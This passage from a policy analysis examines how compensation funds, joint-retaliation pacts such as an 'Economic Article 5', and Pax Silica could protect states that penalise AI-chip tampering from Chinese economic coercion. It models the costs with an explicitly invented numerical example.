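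Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, suggests an insurance fund that subscribing states pay into before any coercion occurs. If contributions were non-refundable, a government could not recover them by leaving, so prepayment would solve the same problem as joint debt. When it made the suggestion, Institut Montaigne thought political support for it was negligible. Governments would also have to find the money at once instead of over 30 years, though the late payments after 1990 suggest that money already in the fund is worth more than a pledge.

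Majority voting reduces the fund the eurozone needs from €149 billion to €46 billion by letting it outvote reluctant members. The coalition would not have majority voting, so it could not make this saving. It would have to satisfy every government whose chips, machines or materials the penalty depended on, but not the others. In Wolf's model, allies lose a significant amount of income if they join the EU's response to China and gain slightly if they stay out, so Wolf concludes that the EU would have to offer them substantial compensation.

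The coalition also could not simply apply the eurozone's percentages to its own members. Kopecky's 0.69 percent is an average for a tariff on all goods, but a mineral ban might cost one member far more than that and barely affect the others.

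## Proposals for joint retaliation: the Economic Article 5 and collective resilience

A compensation fund pays for the damage from retaliation after it has happened. Several authors would rather prevent retaliation by having governments promise to respond together whenever an outside power coerces one of them. Their usual model is Article 5 of NATO's treaty, under which the allies treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The League of Nations promised something similar for trade, but outside the European Union no group of states appears to have such an arrangement today.

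### An Article 5 for trade

Jonas Parello-Plesner, who runs a Danish foundation that promotes democracy, coined the phrase "Economic Article 5" in a 2021 newspaper article. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary-general of NATO, and Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, developed it into a proposal in *Memo on an 'Economic Article 5' to counter authoritarian coercion* (2022).

A democracy could invoke the clause when an authoritarian state used economic pressure to influence the democracy's policy. Blocking imports or exports would clearly count, as would unusually harsh inspections of one country's goods. Rasmussen and Daalder consider a state authoritarian if indices such as Freedom House's rank it "not free", so their clause would not cover American tariff threats over Greenland. It would also exclude any member of a chip governance coalition that was not a democracy.

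The injured member would turn to the alliance, whose members would consult and condemn the coercion. If it continued, they would impose counter-measures at once, though these could not exceed the coercion itself. Rasmussen and Daalder expect Beijing to threaten every member at that point and then back down.

The proposal for an Economic Article 5 includes no voting rule. The clause would be a set of political commitments, because nobody can foresee every case. In the proposal's scenario, all members agree to strict counter-measures, but nothing obliges them to. NATO's Article 5 is also flexible, since each ally takes "such action as it deems necessary". But NATO's shared commands and decades of joint exercises make its promise believable, and a trade alliance would start without them.

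The victim would also get credit lines, help finding new suppliers and access to allied markets without negotiating with each ally separately. In the long run, Rasmussen and Daalder want a common market of democracies, partly to attract hesitant countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia.

Lithuania received some of this help without any such clause. In 2021 it let Taiwan open an office under its own name, and China blocked 0.7 percent of Lithuania's total exports, or 3.2 percent if goods sold through other countries are included. China also held back products that accounted for 3.7 percent of Lithuanian imports. Taiwan then offered a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit, the United States signed a $600 million export credit agreement, and the European Commission approved €130 million in aid for affected companies.

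Melanie Hart, who led the American effort to help Lithuania from the State Department, described it in State of Play's *How should we combat China's economic coercion?* (2026), a podcast recorded at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Lithuania's farm exports to the United States rose 19 percent in a year, helped by an American egg shortage. Hart considers the effort a success, although no ally retaliated against China. But Lithuania sold little to China, and similar help for South Korea would cost far more.

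### Collective resilience

Rasmussen and Daalder do not specify which goods the allies would withhold. Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University and CSIS, tries to work this out in *How to Stop Chinese Coercion* (2022). Under his strategy, which he calls collective resilience, states that China has coerced would jointly threaten to cut off goods that China buys mainly from them.

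One country can hardly retaliate against China alone. South Korea does almost a quarter of its trade with China but accounts for only 6.0 percent of China's trade. Together, however, 16 states that China has coerced supply 39 percent of China's imports. Cha proposes that Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United States found the group and then invite the other twelve. He would admit Lithuania and Palau because they need protection, even though China doesn't depend on anything they sell it.

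The group would respond to Chinese economic measures taken for political purposes, but not to ordinary trade disputes that the WTO can judge. Its founders would state in advance which exports they would restrict. Larger members would offer smaller ones alternative markets and a compensation fund, though Cha does not estimate the fund's size.

Cha has since changed the design in two ways. In his testimony to Congress, *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, Cha (2023) acknowledged that small states might fear becoming China's first target and that others might free-ride. He suggested beginning with the G7 and Australia, which China could not easily target one at a time. At the launch of his 2026 book, he said that each member would need to withhold only one or two goods, so Japan would not have to give up dozens of export lines if China punished Vanuatu. Withholding fewer goods makes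 the promise easier to keep but reduces what China stands to lose.

*China's Weaponization of Trade* (Cha, Kim and Lim, 2026) draws on more than 600 cases of Chinese coercion since 1997. An endorsement on the publisher's page puts the count at over 500, affecting 475 companies and 18 governments. Six hundred cases is about 20 a year, so a pact that answered every one would retaliate every two or three weeks. Many cases involve a single business, such as the NBA, whose games Chinese broadcasters dropped in 2019 over one manager's post about Hong Kong. Members would need to agree on how large a case must be before they retaliate.

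### How much China depends on these goods

Cha uses United Nations trade data to calculate, for each good,

**dependence on a country = China's imports of the good from that country ÷ China's total imports of the good.**

He counts a good as high-dependence if the result is above 70 percent, and also reports how many exceed 90 percent. The totals vary between his publications:

| Source | Exporting countries | Above 70 percent | Above 90 percent |
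|---|---|---|---|
| Cha, December 2022 | 16 coerced states | 406 goods, $31.2 billion | 171 goods, $9.1 billion |
| Cha, May 2023 (2022 data) | 18 coerced states | 412 goods, $46.7 billion | 169 goods, $12.8 billion |
| Cha, May 2023 (2022 data) | G7 and Australia | 395 goods, $37.2 billion | almost 160 goods, $7.5 billion |

*Protection without protectionism*, Cha's article for the George W. Bush Presidential Center, gives a different pair of totals for the G7 and Australia, $24.9 billion and $7.8 billion. The 2026 book uses 2024 trade data and finds nearly 600 goods above 70 percent for 18 coerced states.

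Some of the variation comes from which countries are counted, since the G7 and Australia leave out South Korea. Trade values also change from year to year, and a small shift can change the total sharply because a good's entire value is added once its share passes 70 percent. Between the first two publications, the number of American goods fell from 94 to 87 while their value rose from $6.0 billion to $11.5 billion, so a few valuable products probably account for much of the increase. The list may also omit the largest dependence, since China buys nearly 60 percent of its imported iron ore from Australia, which is below the threshold.

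None of these sums is large for China, which imported about $2.7 trillion of goods in 2022. The 412 goods made up less than 2 percent of that. But trade value can understate the damage, because the lack of a cheap part can stop expensive production, as the shortage of Nexperia's chips showed. It can also overstate the damage, since Cha's examples include whisky, cultured pearls and grass seed for football pitches, all of which China could do without for some time.

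The formula also leaves out China's own production. Suppose China uses 500 tonnes of a material a year, producing 400 and importing 100, 94 of them from Japan. Its dependence on Japan is 94 percent by Cha's measure, although Japan supplies less than a fifth of what China uses.

Cha, Kim and Lim therefore also divided China's exports of a good by its imports, to test whether China could replace the imports with its own production. If China exports twice as much as it imports, it can keep some exports at home. A ratio near or below 1 suggests that replacement would be costly. The test is useful but can mislead. In the example above, China exports nothing, so its ratio is zero and the material appears hard to replace, even though Chinese factories already make most of it and might be able to make more.

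### Withholding silver powder

Silver powder, which Chinese manufacturers need for solar panels, is one of Cha's favourite examples. In 2024 Japan supplied about 94 percent of China's imports, and the United States and Taiwan supplied nearly all the rest. Cha had earlier named South Korea as a supplier too. If these governments acted together, China would have almost no other foreign source. If only Japan acted, the others could expand their sales, though from a very small share.

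At the launch, Cha gave no estimate of what an embargo would cost, but the trade data put an upper limit on Japan's loss. The 124 Japanese goods above the 70 percent line in 2022, including silver powder, brought in $5.0 billion. The actual loss would be far lower, because much of the powder's price is the price of its silver, which a Japanese company could sell elsewhere. If silver made up 90 percent of the price, losing $1 billion of powder exports would cost Japan about $100 million in processing income.

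China could lose much more. If the powder accounted for a tenth of the cost of a solar panel, a $1 billion shortfall would prevent the production of panels that cost $10 billion to make. That is the appeal of the strategy, but the figure holds only if Chinese factories have no stocks and no other source of powder. China also has its own silver, so Japan's advantage would last only until Chinese companies acquired the equipment and skill to turn it into powder of the right quality. Some of the missing panels would also have gone to buyers in the countries imposing the embargo.

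### Teer's larger threat

Joris Teer, an analyst at the EU's Institute for Security Studies, proposes threatening China with losses on a different scale. In his September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that the allies should protect their own markets for critical minerals so that mines and refineries outside China can survive. They should also threaten to limit China's access to those markets and to semiconductor technology if it restricts supplies further.

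Teer thinks that grants to individual mines will fail without other measures, because China holds too many industrial chokepoints for governments to subsidise a replacement for each. *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon* (Teer, 2026), an earlier paper, describes the protections in more detail. Governments would first finance production and support it with a joint, preferably temporary, price floor. Tariffs and public purchasing rules would then favour materials from Europe and its partners. Any country that was not a rival could join if it adopted the same protections, and Teer especially wants producers such as Malaysia, Brazil and the Democratic Republic of Congo to do so.

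The threat is meant to cover the years before those mines can replace Chinese supplies. Teer wants the EU to activate its Anti-Coercion Instrument, prepare export controls on chip technology and align its retaliation with that of Japan and the United States. He calls this "escalate-to-deescalate", meaning a response strong enough to convince Beijing that escalating further would do China too much harm.

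Access to Western markets and chip technology matters far more to China than silver powder does. But if the allies had already put tariffs on Chinese minerals, they would have less market access left to withdraw. A chip governance coalition would probably also have used a ban on chips or chipmaking machines to punish the tampering, so it could only threaten to extend that ban. And because China's mineral controls have usually followed American tariffs or technology restrictions, a new threat of this kind could provoke the supply cut it was meant to prevent.

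### A pact without Washington

Cha and Teer both count on American participation, which looked less certain in 2026. In a March lecture, Cha noted that Japan and South Korea now faced economic coercion from Washington too, according to Indiana University's *Event Recap* (2026). Middle powers, which have considerable economies but less weight than the United States or China, might therefore have to defend one another. Crebo-Rediker proposes that the other G7 members coordinate their counter-measures without Washington if necessary.

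In *Managing the Challenges of the Global Economy Without Breaking It* (July 2026), Saori Katada, a specialist in Asian political economy, proposes a version of collective defence without retaliation. Katada observes that small and middle powers are defending trade rules while the United States shows little interest in leading. The core of Japan's effort is the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Japan rescued in 2017–18 and whose members now cooperate with the EU. The members would protect themselves by finding more suppliers and customers. Japan did this after China restricted rare earth exports to it in 2010, and cut its dependence on Chinese supply from over 90 percent to between 50 and 60 percent in four years.

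Cha's figures give a rough idea of how much leverage a retaliatory pact would lose without the United States. Removing American goods from the 2022 total for the G7 and Australia leaves 308 goods worth $25.6 billion, or 69 percent of the original value. South Korea, which is not in that total, could replace some of the loss. On this measure, the middle powers would keep most of their leverage over China, but they would lose the American chips and software that make Teer's threat so strong.

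They would also have to decide whether the pact covered American coercion. At the book launch, Cha described President Trump's tariff threats over Greenland as economic coercion because they had a political aim. He did not count the "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025, which he considered a response to other countries' tariff rates. Under his definition, a pact that covered American coercion would have had to act against the United States over Greenland. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence and would have had strong reasons to stay out. A pact limited to China would be easier for them to join, but would look more like an alliance against one country than a general rule.

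### Backfilling and the Australian case

Whatever its membership, a pact does little for a coerced member if the other members take over the sales it loses. In 2020 Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, and from May China restricted imports of Australian barley, beef, coal, copper, wine and other goods, with a tariff of 80.5 percent on barley. China was buying 37 percent of Australia's exports at the time, so the damage could have been severe.

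Many exporters found other customers. Coal sales to China fell almost to zero, but by early 2021 sales to India, Japan, South Korea and other countries had nearly doubled, and Australia was earning more from coal than before, according to Rasmussen and Daalder. Wine exports had not fully recovered by mid-2022. China did not restrict imports of Australian iron ore.

These figures show who bought Australia's coal but not who supplied China instead, so they do not measure backfilling. The clearest numbers on backfilling come from an earlier dispute between China and Norway. After a Norwegian committee gave the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize to a Chinese dissident, Cha reports, Norway's share of China's salmon market fell from almost 94 percent to 37 percent within a year. Other suppliers' share therefore rose from about 6 percent to 63 percent, so Chinese buyers could still get salmon while Norway lost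 $60 million in sales.

A promise not to backfill would make such measures more expensive for China, but it could also hurt the country it was meant to protect. Suppose Australia sells 100 shiploads of coal to China, Canada sells 100 to Japan, and China then bans Australian coal. If Canada backfills, it sends its coal to China, Japan buys from Australia instead, and the only loss is the extra freight. If Canada refuses and keeps selling to Japan, China is 100 shiploads short, but Australia has 100 it can't sell. For a standard commodity like coal, the pledge would have to come with a promise to buy the victim's goods or compensate it. The pledge would do less harm for salmon or wine, because rivals that take over the victim's lost market don't give up one of similar size that the victim could supply instead.

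Governments would also need a way to enforce the pledge. They could cap each member's sales of the affected good to China at the average of the previous three years, but most democracies have no licensing system for barley or wine and would need a new law. They would have to measure sales monthly, decide what to do about existing contracts and set an end date for the cap. Rasmussen and Daalder suggest that companies disclose when they benefit from Chinese trade measures, which would help with monitoring. A milder arrangement would let companies sell more but tax the extra profit and pay the revenue to the victim, which would raise c, the share of losses that partners repay. Neither arrangement would bind suppliers outside the pact, such as Brazil or Russia.

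### Does coercion succeed often enough?

Drezner, a political scientist who reviewed Cha's proposal on his blog, doubts that the threat justifies such an effort. He sees few strategic gains for China and quotes the scholar Audrye Wong, who finds that Beijing mostly obtains short-term concessions such as a legislator's silence on human rights. In the RAND paper *Countering Chinese Coercion*, Frederick and Shatz (2022) also judge that China's campaigns have had mixed success.

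Cha replies that coercion can affect a country's later decisions even when the country keeps the policy it was punished for. South Korea kept the American missile defence system that China had punished it for hosting in 2016, but a later president promised not to join wider missile defence with the United States and Japan. Cha also believes the experience made Seoul more cautious about excluding the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. Bethany Allen, who heads China investigations at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and spoke at the same event, thinks fear of punishment helps Beijing more than the punishment itself.

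Cha and Allen are probably right that the targets' immediate reactions understate the effect of coercion. The size of the hidden effect is much harder to show, because a government that avoids offending China may have other reasons for doing so. If fear is the main problem, a simpler remedy may be available. Hart said her team often helped leaders by explaining which Chinese measures were likely and which were not, because some overestimated Beijing's leverage. The experience of Australia's coal exporters might have been useful evidence for those leaders.

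Hart is sceptical of joint retaliation for another reason. Coerced countries usually asked her to help keep the dispute calm, because they expected China to hit them hardest if larger powers joined in, and because investors might leave while the dispute lasted. A pact could let the victim decide whether to invoke it, as Rasmussen and Daalder propose, but China would then concentrate on persuading the victim not to invoke it.

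### Would China find substitutes?

Cha accepts that China could replace several of the goods on his list, but thinks replacing many at once would be too expensive. He points out that Beijing has been careful with goods it needs, and never threatened Australia's iron ore or Samsung's memory chips even while it was punishing Australia and South Korea.

This shows that China avoids harming itself when it chooses the goods. It is weaker evidence that China would give way if other governments chose them, since yielding in public could do Beijing more political damage than a shortage would. Cha also says that China is already reducing its dependence, especially on Japan. If Nexperia's Chinese arm could replace its European wafers in under a year, threats to withhold some of the 406 goods might not stay effective for long.

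Companies could also weaken the threat. Katada doubts that businesses are as loyal to their country as soldiers are, and expects firms with global networks to route goods around a ban. Rasmussen and Daalder answer that many companies left Russia in 2022 without waiting for orders. But Russia was a small market for most of them, and it had invaded its neighbour. A Japanese chemical company might be asked to give up its best customer for a much less visible cause, such as China's refusal to buy Lithuanian beef.

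### Trade law and the risk of escalation

WTO members must normally treat one another alike, so withholding silver powder from China alone could break WTO rules. Rasmussen and Daalder argue that coercion for political ends lies outside trade law and violates a state's sovereignty, which gives the victim a right to respond under general international law. They cite the European Commission's explanation of its anti-coercion law. Cha relies on an analysis from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which co-published Rasmussen and Daalder's memo.

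That reasoning fits the EU better than a looser pact. The Commission considers that a third country injures the whole Union when it coerces one member. If China coerced Australia, Canada would not itself be injured, so it would have a weaker claim to retaliate. In practice, the law may not restrain governments much. WTO cases are slow, and the WTO can do little about unofficial measures. One such measure was the disappearance of Chinese tour groups from South Korea, which cost South Korea an estimated $15.6 billion.

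Escalation is a more serious danger. Katada calls collective resilience a "weaponization of counter-weaponization" that could start an arms race and break up the world economy. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, likewise warns that everyone becomes less secure when everyone tries to use economic dependencies in this way. Cha answers that his strategy works by threat, and that the members would withhold nothing if China stopped coercing them.

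Drezner expects Beijing to test the pact at least once, so the members should assume that they will have to carry out the threat. The closest thing to a test came between 2023 and 2025, when the United States and China answered each other's export controls on chips and minerals until their presidents agreed on a truce. Both sides stopped short of a complete break, which supports Cha's argument. But each round added to the goods under control, and the truce removed only some of the restrictions.

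### Would distant members keep the promise?

Cha says the pact needs "political will", a phrase that makes Drezner suspicious. Drezner cites the political scientist David Kang, who finds that hardly any East Asian country has committed to an anti-China position. In a 2022 survey of Southeast Asian elites, 43 percent would have chosen China over the United States if forced to take sides. Drezner concedes that Cha relies more on European allies than on these countries, which improves the plan's chances. Rasmussen and Daalder admitted that the solidarity needed did not exist in 2022, but they expected Russia's war in Ukraine to create it.

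There was little sign of this during China's campaign against Japan in the winter of 2025–26. Cha had hoped that South Korea, Australia and the United States would at least criticise Beijing openly. Instead, he said in January, the Trump administration told Prime Minister Takaichi to tone down her remarks, and Seoul called the dispute a matter between Japan and China. Neither government broke a promise, since neither had signed a pact, but both were on Cha's list of founding members, along with Japan.

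Members could design a pact to survive some defections. Suppose that the G7 countries and Australia each have an 80 percent chance of keeping their word, independently of the others. The chance that all eight would act is about 17 percent (0.8⁸), but on average more than six would. A threat that requires every member to agree would therefore be much weaker than one under which each restricts its own one or two goods without waiting for the rest. In practice, the chances would not be independent. A government that saw the United States hesitate would be more likely to hesitate too, and a member that sold China the same goods as the victim could profit by doing nothing.

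## Would these arrangements make governments punish chip tampering?

No group of states has promised to punish chip tampering, and none appears to have promised to protect a member that punishes it. The closest thing to a chip governance coalition is Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains. Stockpiles, compensation and joint threats could in principle make a government willing to impose a penalty even if it is exposed to economic coercion. But the benefits of punishing may only slightly outweigh the risks, and doubts about the evidence of tampering could be enough to dissuade the government.

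### What Pax Silica's members have agreed

Seven countries launched Pax Silica in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the group's declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission announced in June that the EU had joined (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister signed that month too, while his government was lobbying Washington against the bill that threatens ASML's sales to China.

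Taiwan's position is less clear. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, one more than ITIF's total. The difference may be Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state.

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members acknowledge the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. Each government therefore enforces its own rules, and the members share no rule against chip tampering. The declaration contains no penalties, no compensation, and no trigger for helping a member. Bean notes that critics have called the group non-binding and unfocused.

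Ten governments went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed on a broad description of the technologies they want to protect, recognised the importance of addressing economic coercion and proposed five working groups, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). One group would cover security and resilience, and could eventually draft rules on tampering.

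The members currently have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The article also reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU governments feared the American proposals were too broad.

There is some money, but it is for other purposes. In March the U.S. State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Such investments might eventually raise s, the share of a loss that other suppliers avert, but they would not compensate a member for retaliation. The department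 has also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, beginning in Panama. That might help customs officers find smuggled chips, but it would not show whether someone had altered a chip after delivery.

### A duty to report tampering

The Chip Security Act would add a legal duty to report tampering, at least for American exporters. A House committee approved the bill 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's March 2026 version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, and a year to write the reporting rule. Companies would have to report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations, including when there was evidence of tampering. They would first have a reasonable time to check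 or repair the mechanism.

Rehman objects that the inspections the department could require would be "periodic", not necessarily unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors came. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip. Those records would help a coalition, because inspectors need to know which chips should be in a building before they can tell which are missing.

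In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that staff of Nvidia, an association member, had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

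As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defence act that would carry the bill. The final wording matters because the House's June amendment would make the duty to report tampering optional.

Even the strictest version of the reporting duty would send reports to an American agency, so an ally would learn of tampering only if the US government shared them. The duty also would not protect an ally that then penalised the tampering from economic coercion.

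Another bill in the same package could weaken the coalition's penalties. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reports. If the US withholds its best chips however China behaves, the coalition can only threaten to cut off older models such as the H200.

### What treaty designs offer

Ansari surveys four sets of proposed international agreements on AI chips, including a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would enforce limits through licences and caps on computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that location checks could support agreements under which only those who follow responsible standards may have advanced chips. The penalty would then be losing access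 to the chips, and regulators might even disable chips found in a prohibited place.

Neither paper describes compensation for a government that suffers retaliation after imposing such a penalty. Both are mainly about hardware, so a treaty draft could contain a clause that they do not mention. But if the designers have considered who would bear the cost of enforcement, their thinking has had little influence on the technical literature, which is mainly about detection. A government with excellent evidence of tampering could still be afraid to act on it.

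Better evidence will also take time. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that can meter their own computation will take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. Meanwhile, new manufacturers may enter the market, and the current ones would then achieve less by withholding their products.

### What four members could withhold, and what they could lose

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be valuable members of a chip governance coalition because their companies make things that AI chips require. China is the state most able to retaliate against all four, so it is the assumed target here.

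| Member | What it could withhold | Main exposure to retaliation | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines and servicing | Chips finished in China, and minerals | Stocks and other suppliers |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and chemicals | Rare earths and other dual-use imports | Stocks and other suppliers |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Sales to China and factories there | Money, for lost sales |
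| Taiwan | Production of advanced chips by TSMC | Military pressure | Neither money nor stocks |

For the Netherlands, ASML's lost sales would be part of K, the cost of the penalty itself. The Nexperia dispute is a better guide to L. It suggests that a Dutch compensation claim might be quite small, because carmakers in other countries would bear much of the damage.

Japan makes most of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print circuits. Factories use them up continuously, so withholding them would disrupt production sooner than withholding new machines. Japan's mineral stocks and magnet makers give it some protection, but it was already under Chinese export restrictions in 2026. Its government might not want a second dispute before it had settled the first, or it might think it had less left to lose.

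South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. The only other large maker is Micron, an American company, so a South Korean ban would work much better if Washington joined it. Both Korean companies have memory factories in China. Beijing could send inspectors there or delay permits, as it did with the Lotte group's supermarkets in 2017 after Lotte gave up land for an American missile defence system. A fund could pay for lost output, but compensating a company for abandoning a factory worth billions of dollars would be much harder.

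Taiwan has the most leverage, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan has already used export controls against Chinese companies, adding Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its control list in June 2025. But China claims Taiwan as its territory and could respond to a penalty with military exercises, shipping inspections or a blockade.

Even a small increase in the risk of a blockade could outweigh everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that a blockade would cost Taiwan $500 billion and that the penalty made one more likely by one percentage point. The penalty would then add $5 billion to Taiwan's expected losses. Taiwan's allies could not remove this risk by buying its exports or stockpiling its imports. They would have to offer military support, which most would be reluctant to promise over altered chips. A coalition might do better to let another member announce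 the penalty while Taiwan quietly applied its existing export rules.

### An invented example

This example uses the participation condition to show how the different kinds of protection combine. The figures are invented, and amounts are in billions of dollars. A government would gain B = 1 from taking part in a penalty and avoid D = 0.5 in costs that its partners impose on those who stay out, for a total benefit of 1.5. Imposing the penalty costs K = 0.5. Retaliation has a probability of p = 0.6 and would cost L = 10 without any protection.

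Without protection, the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.5, more than four times the gain. The government stays out.

Suppose stocks and other suppliers avert 40 percent of the loss (s = 0.4) and partners repay half of what remains (c = 0.5). The government then bears only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of the loss. Its expected cost falls sharply to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.3, but this is still too high for it to join. If joint threats also halve the probability of retaliation, the cost falls to 1.4 and the government joins.

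| Situation | p | L | Share the state bears | Expected cost | Gain | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.6 | 10 | 100% | 6.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Stocks and compensation | 0.6 | 10 | 30% | 2.3 | 1.5 | No |
| Joint threats as well | 0.3 | 10 | 30% | 1.4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Target threatens more | 0.3 | 12 | 30% | 1.58 | 1.5 | No |

The last row shows how the target could respond. If it threatens a loss of 12 instead of 10, the expected cost rises to 1.58 and the government refuses again. The target only has to make this threat believable, not carry it out. The coalition could answer by raising the repaid share from 50 to 54 percent, or the share averted by stocks and suppliers from 40 to about 45 percent. But the target might then threaten a slightly larger loss, and it can change its threats faster than governments can build stockpiles or agree on budgets.

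The example favours protection in one respect, because it treats a 30 percent chance of losing 3 billion as no worse than a certain loss of 0.9 billion. A cautious government would probably want a wider margin.

### Why anyone would contribute

If retaliation causes a loss L of $10 billion, stockpiles and other suppliers avert $4 billion of it. The enforcing state bears half of the remaining $6 billion, and its partners must pay the other $3 billion, which is 12 times the size of the announced Pax Silica Fund. If L is $12 billion, the partners owe $3.6 billion.

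Partners would also have a financial interest in making the joint threats work. Without the threats, they would have to reimburse about 72 percent of the remaining loss to persuade the government to join. They would have a 0.6 probability of paying $4.3 billion, or $2.6 billion on average. With the threats, they would pay $0.9 billion on average.

Each partner still needs its own reason to pay. Suppose ten partners share the cost equally and each gains security worth $100 million from the penalty. Together they gain $1 billion for an expected payment of $0.9 billion, so the scheme is just worthwhile for the group. But each partner would get the same benefit if only the other nine paid. And once retaliation has happened, each must pay $300 million for a benefit it may already have received.

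At that point, the best reason for a partner to pay is that if it refuses, it cannot expect help when it becomes the enforcing state, and the coalition's promises will be worth less to everyone. This is a strong reason for Japan or the Netherlands, which could well be the next target. It is much weaker for a member that makes nothing essential to the penalty and is unlikely to be asked to enforce anything. Such a member might pay in return for another benefit, such as reliable access to AI chips. Collecting contributions in advance would reduce the temptation to refuse later, but it would not persuade a reluctant government to contribute in the first place.

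Contributors might also become targets. If China restricted exports to every country that paid into the fund, the fund would have to compensate its own donors.

### What counts as proof

An inspector may find apparent signs of tampering that have innocent causes. A technician could break a seal by accident, a faulty update could alter firmware, and a network failure could stop a chip from responding to location checks. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act allows for such faults by giving companies time to check and repair a mechanism before reporting.

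False alarms could outnumber real ones even with accurate equipment. Suppose a country holds 100,000 governed chips, 20 of which someone has altered. If the checks catch 90 percent of altered chips and wrongly flag one unaltered chip in a thousand, they will produce 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only around 15 percent of the alarms would be real. An alarm should therefore start an inspection, and no penalty should follow until inspectors have examined the chip.

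Evidence about how someone used a chip is weaker than evidence that someone altered it. According to Ansari, software can recognise AI training in data centres with about 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. No published study has measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training.

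The accused state may also have a plausible justification for tampering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and cited American calls for location tracking. A state in China's position could admit altering a chip but say it was removing a foreign back door. Partners that distrusted American technology might find this persuasive.

Some of the best evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages. A government could lose the source by revealing this evidence, but if it kept the evidence secret, its partners would have to risk their trade on its word. The Dutch minister faced this difficulty when he declined to publish his evidence on Nexperia. A coalition could let a few cleared officials from several members see the secret material. An even safer option would be to use intelligence only to decide where to inspect, and to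 base the penalty on what inspectors found.

### When support is due

Partners may agree that tampering took place but disagree about whether they owe the enforcing state anything. They could argue that the penalty was too harsh, that the enforcing state acted before the inspectors had finished, or that China delayed the mineral licences for some other reason.

These doubts reduce the value of compensation before any dispute arises. In the invented example, suppose the government sees only an 80 percent chance that its partners will accept the claim and pay. The share it expects them to repay falls from 50 to 40 percent, and its expected cost rises from 1.4 to 1.58, so it refuses to join, as it did when the target threatened a larger loss. It would join only if it thought the chance of being paid was at least about 89 percent.

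A coalition could settle most of this in advance. Members could agree on a list of penalties for each type of breach, and promise to support any member that imposed a listed penalty after the inspectors found a breach. They could also presume that any new restriction on the enforcing state within, say, a year of the penalty was retaliation, unless a large majority decided otherwise. This would sometimes compensate the state for losses that had other causes, but it would not have to argue at length about China's motives while its factories were short of materials.

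Small breaches need smaller penalties. If inspectors find 50 altered chips in a large data centre, a penalty may add little security, while the accused state could retaliate as strongly as it would over 50,000. In the example, lowering B from 1 to 0.2 reduces the total gain to 0.7, which is half the expected cost even with full protection. A smaller penalty, such as suspending new chip deliveries to that data centre, might cost the enforcing state only 0.1. If retaliation shrank in proportion, to L = 2, the expected cost would fall to 0.28 and the government would act.

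The accused state might still retaliate disproportionately, but it would find a mineral ban harder to justify in a dispute over one building's chips. The greater danger is that a state could alter a few chips at a time without ever provoking a serious penalty. Members could prevent this by adding up breaches over several years and agreeing in advance on the total that would trigger the heavier penalty.

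### When the accused is the United States or another member

A coalition would also have to decide what to do if one of its own members tampered with chips. American companies operate more AI computing power than any other country's companies, so an agreement that limited computing would restrict them at least as much as their Chinese rivals. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the San Francisco Declaration, buys many American AI chips and could also be accused of tampering.

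In principle, the four governments in the table have great leverage over the United States, because Nvidia could not make its best chips without TSMC, Korean memory, Japanese chemicals and ASML's machines. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. Washington could also raise tariffs, as it threatened to do over Greenland, or withhold the American parts and software that these suppliers need. A mineral stockpile would give the four governments little protection against any of these pressures.

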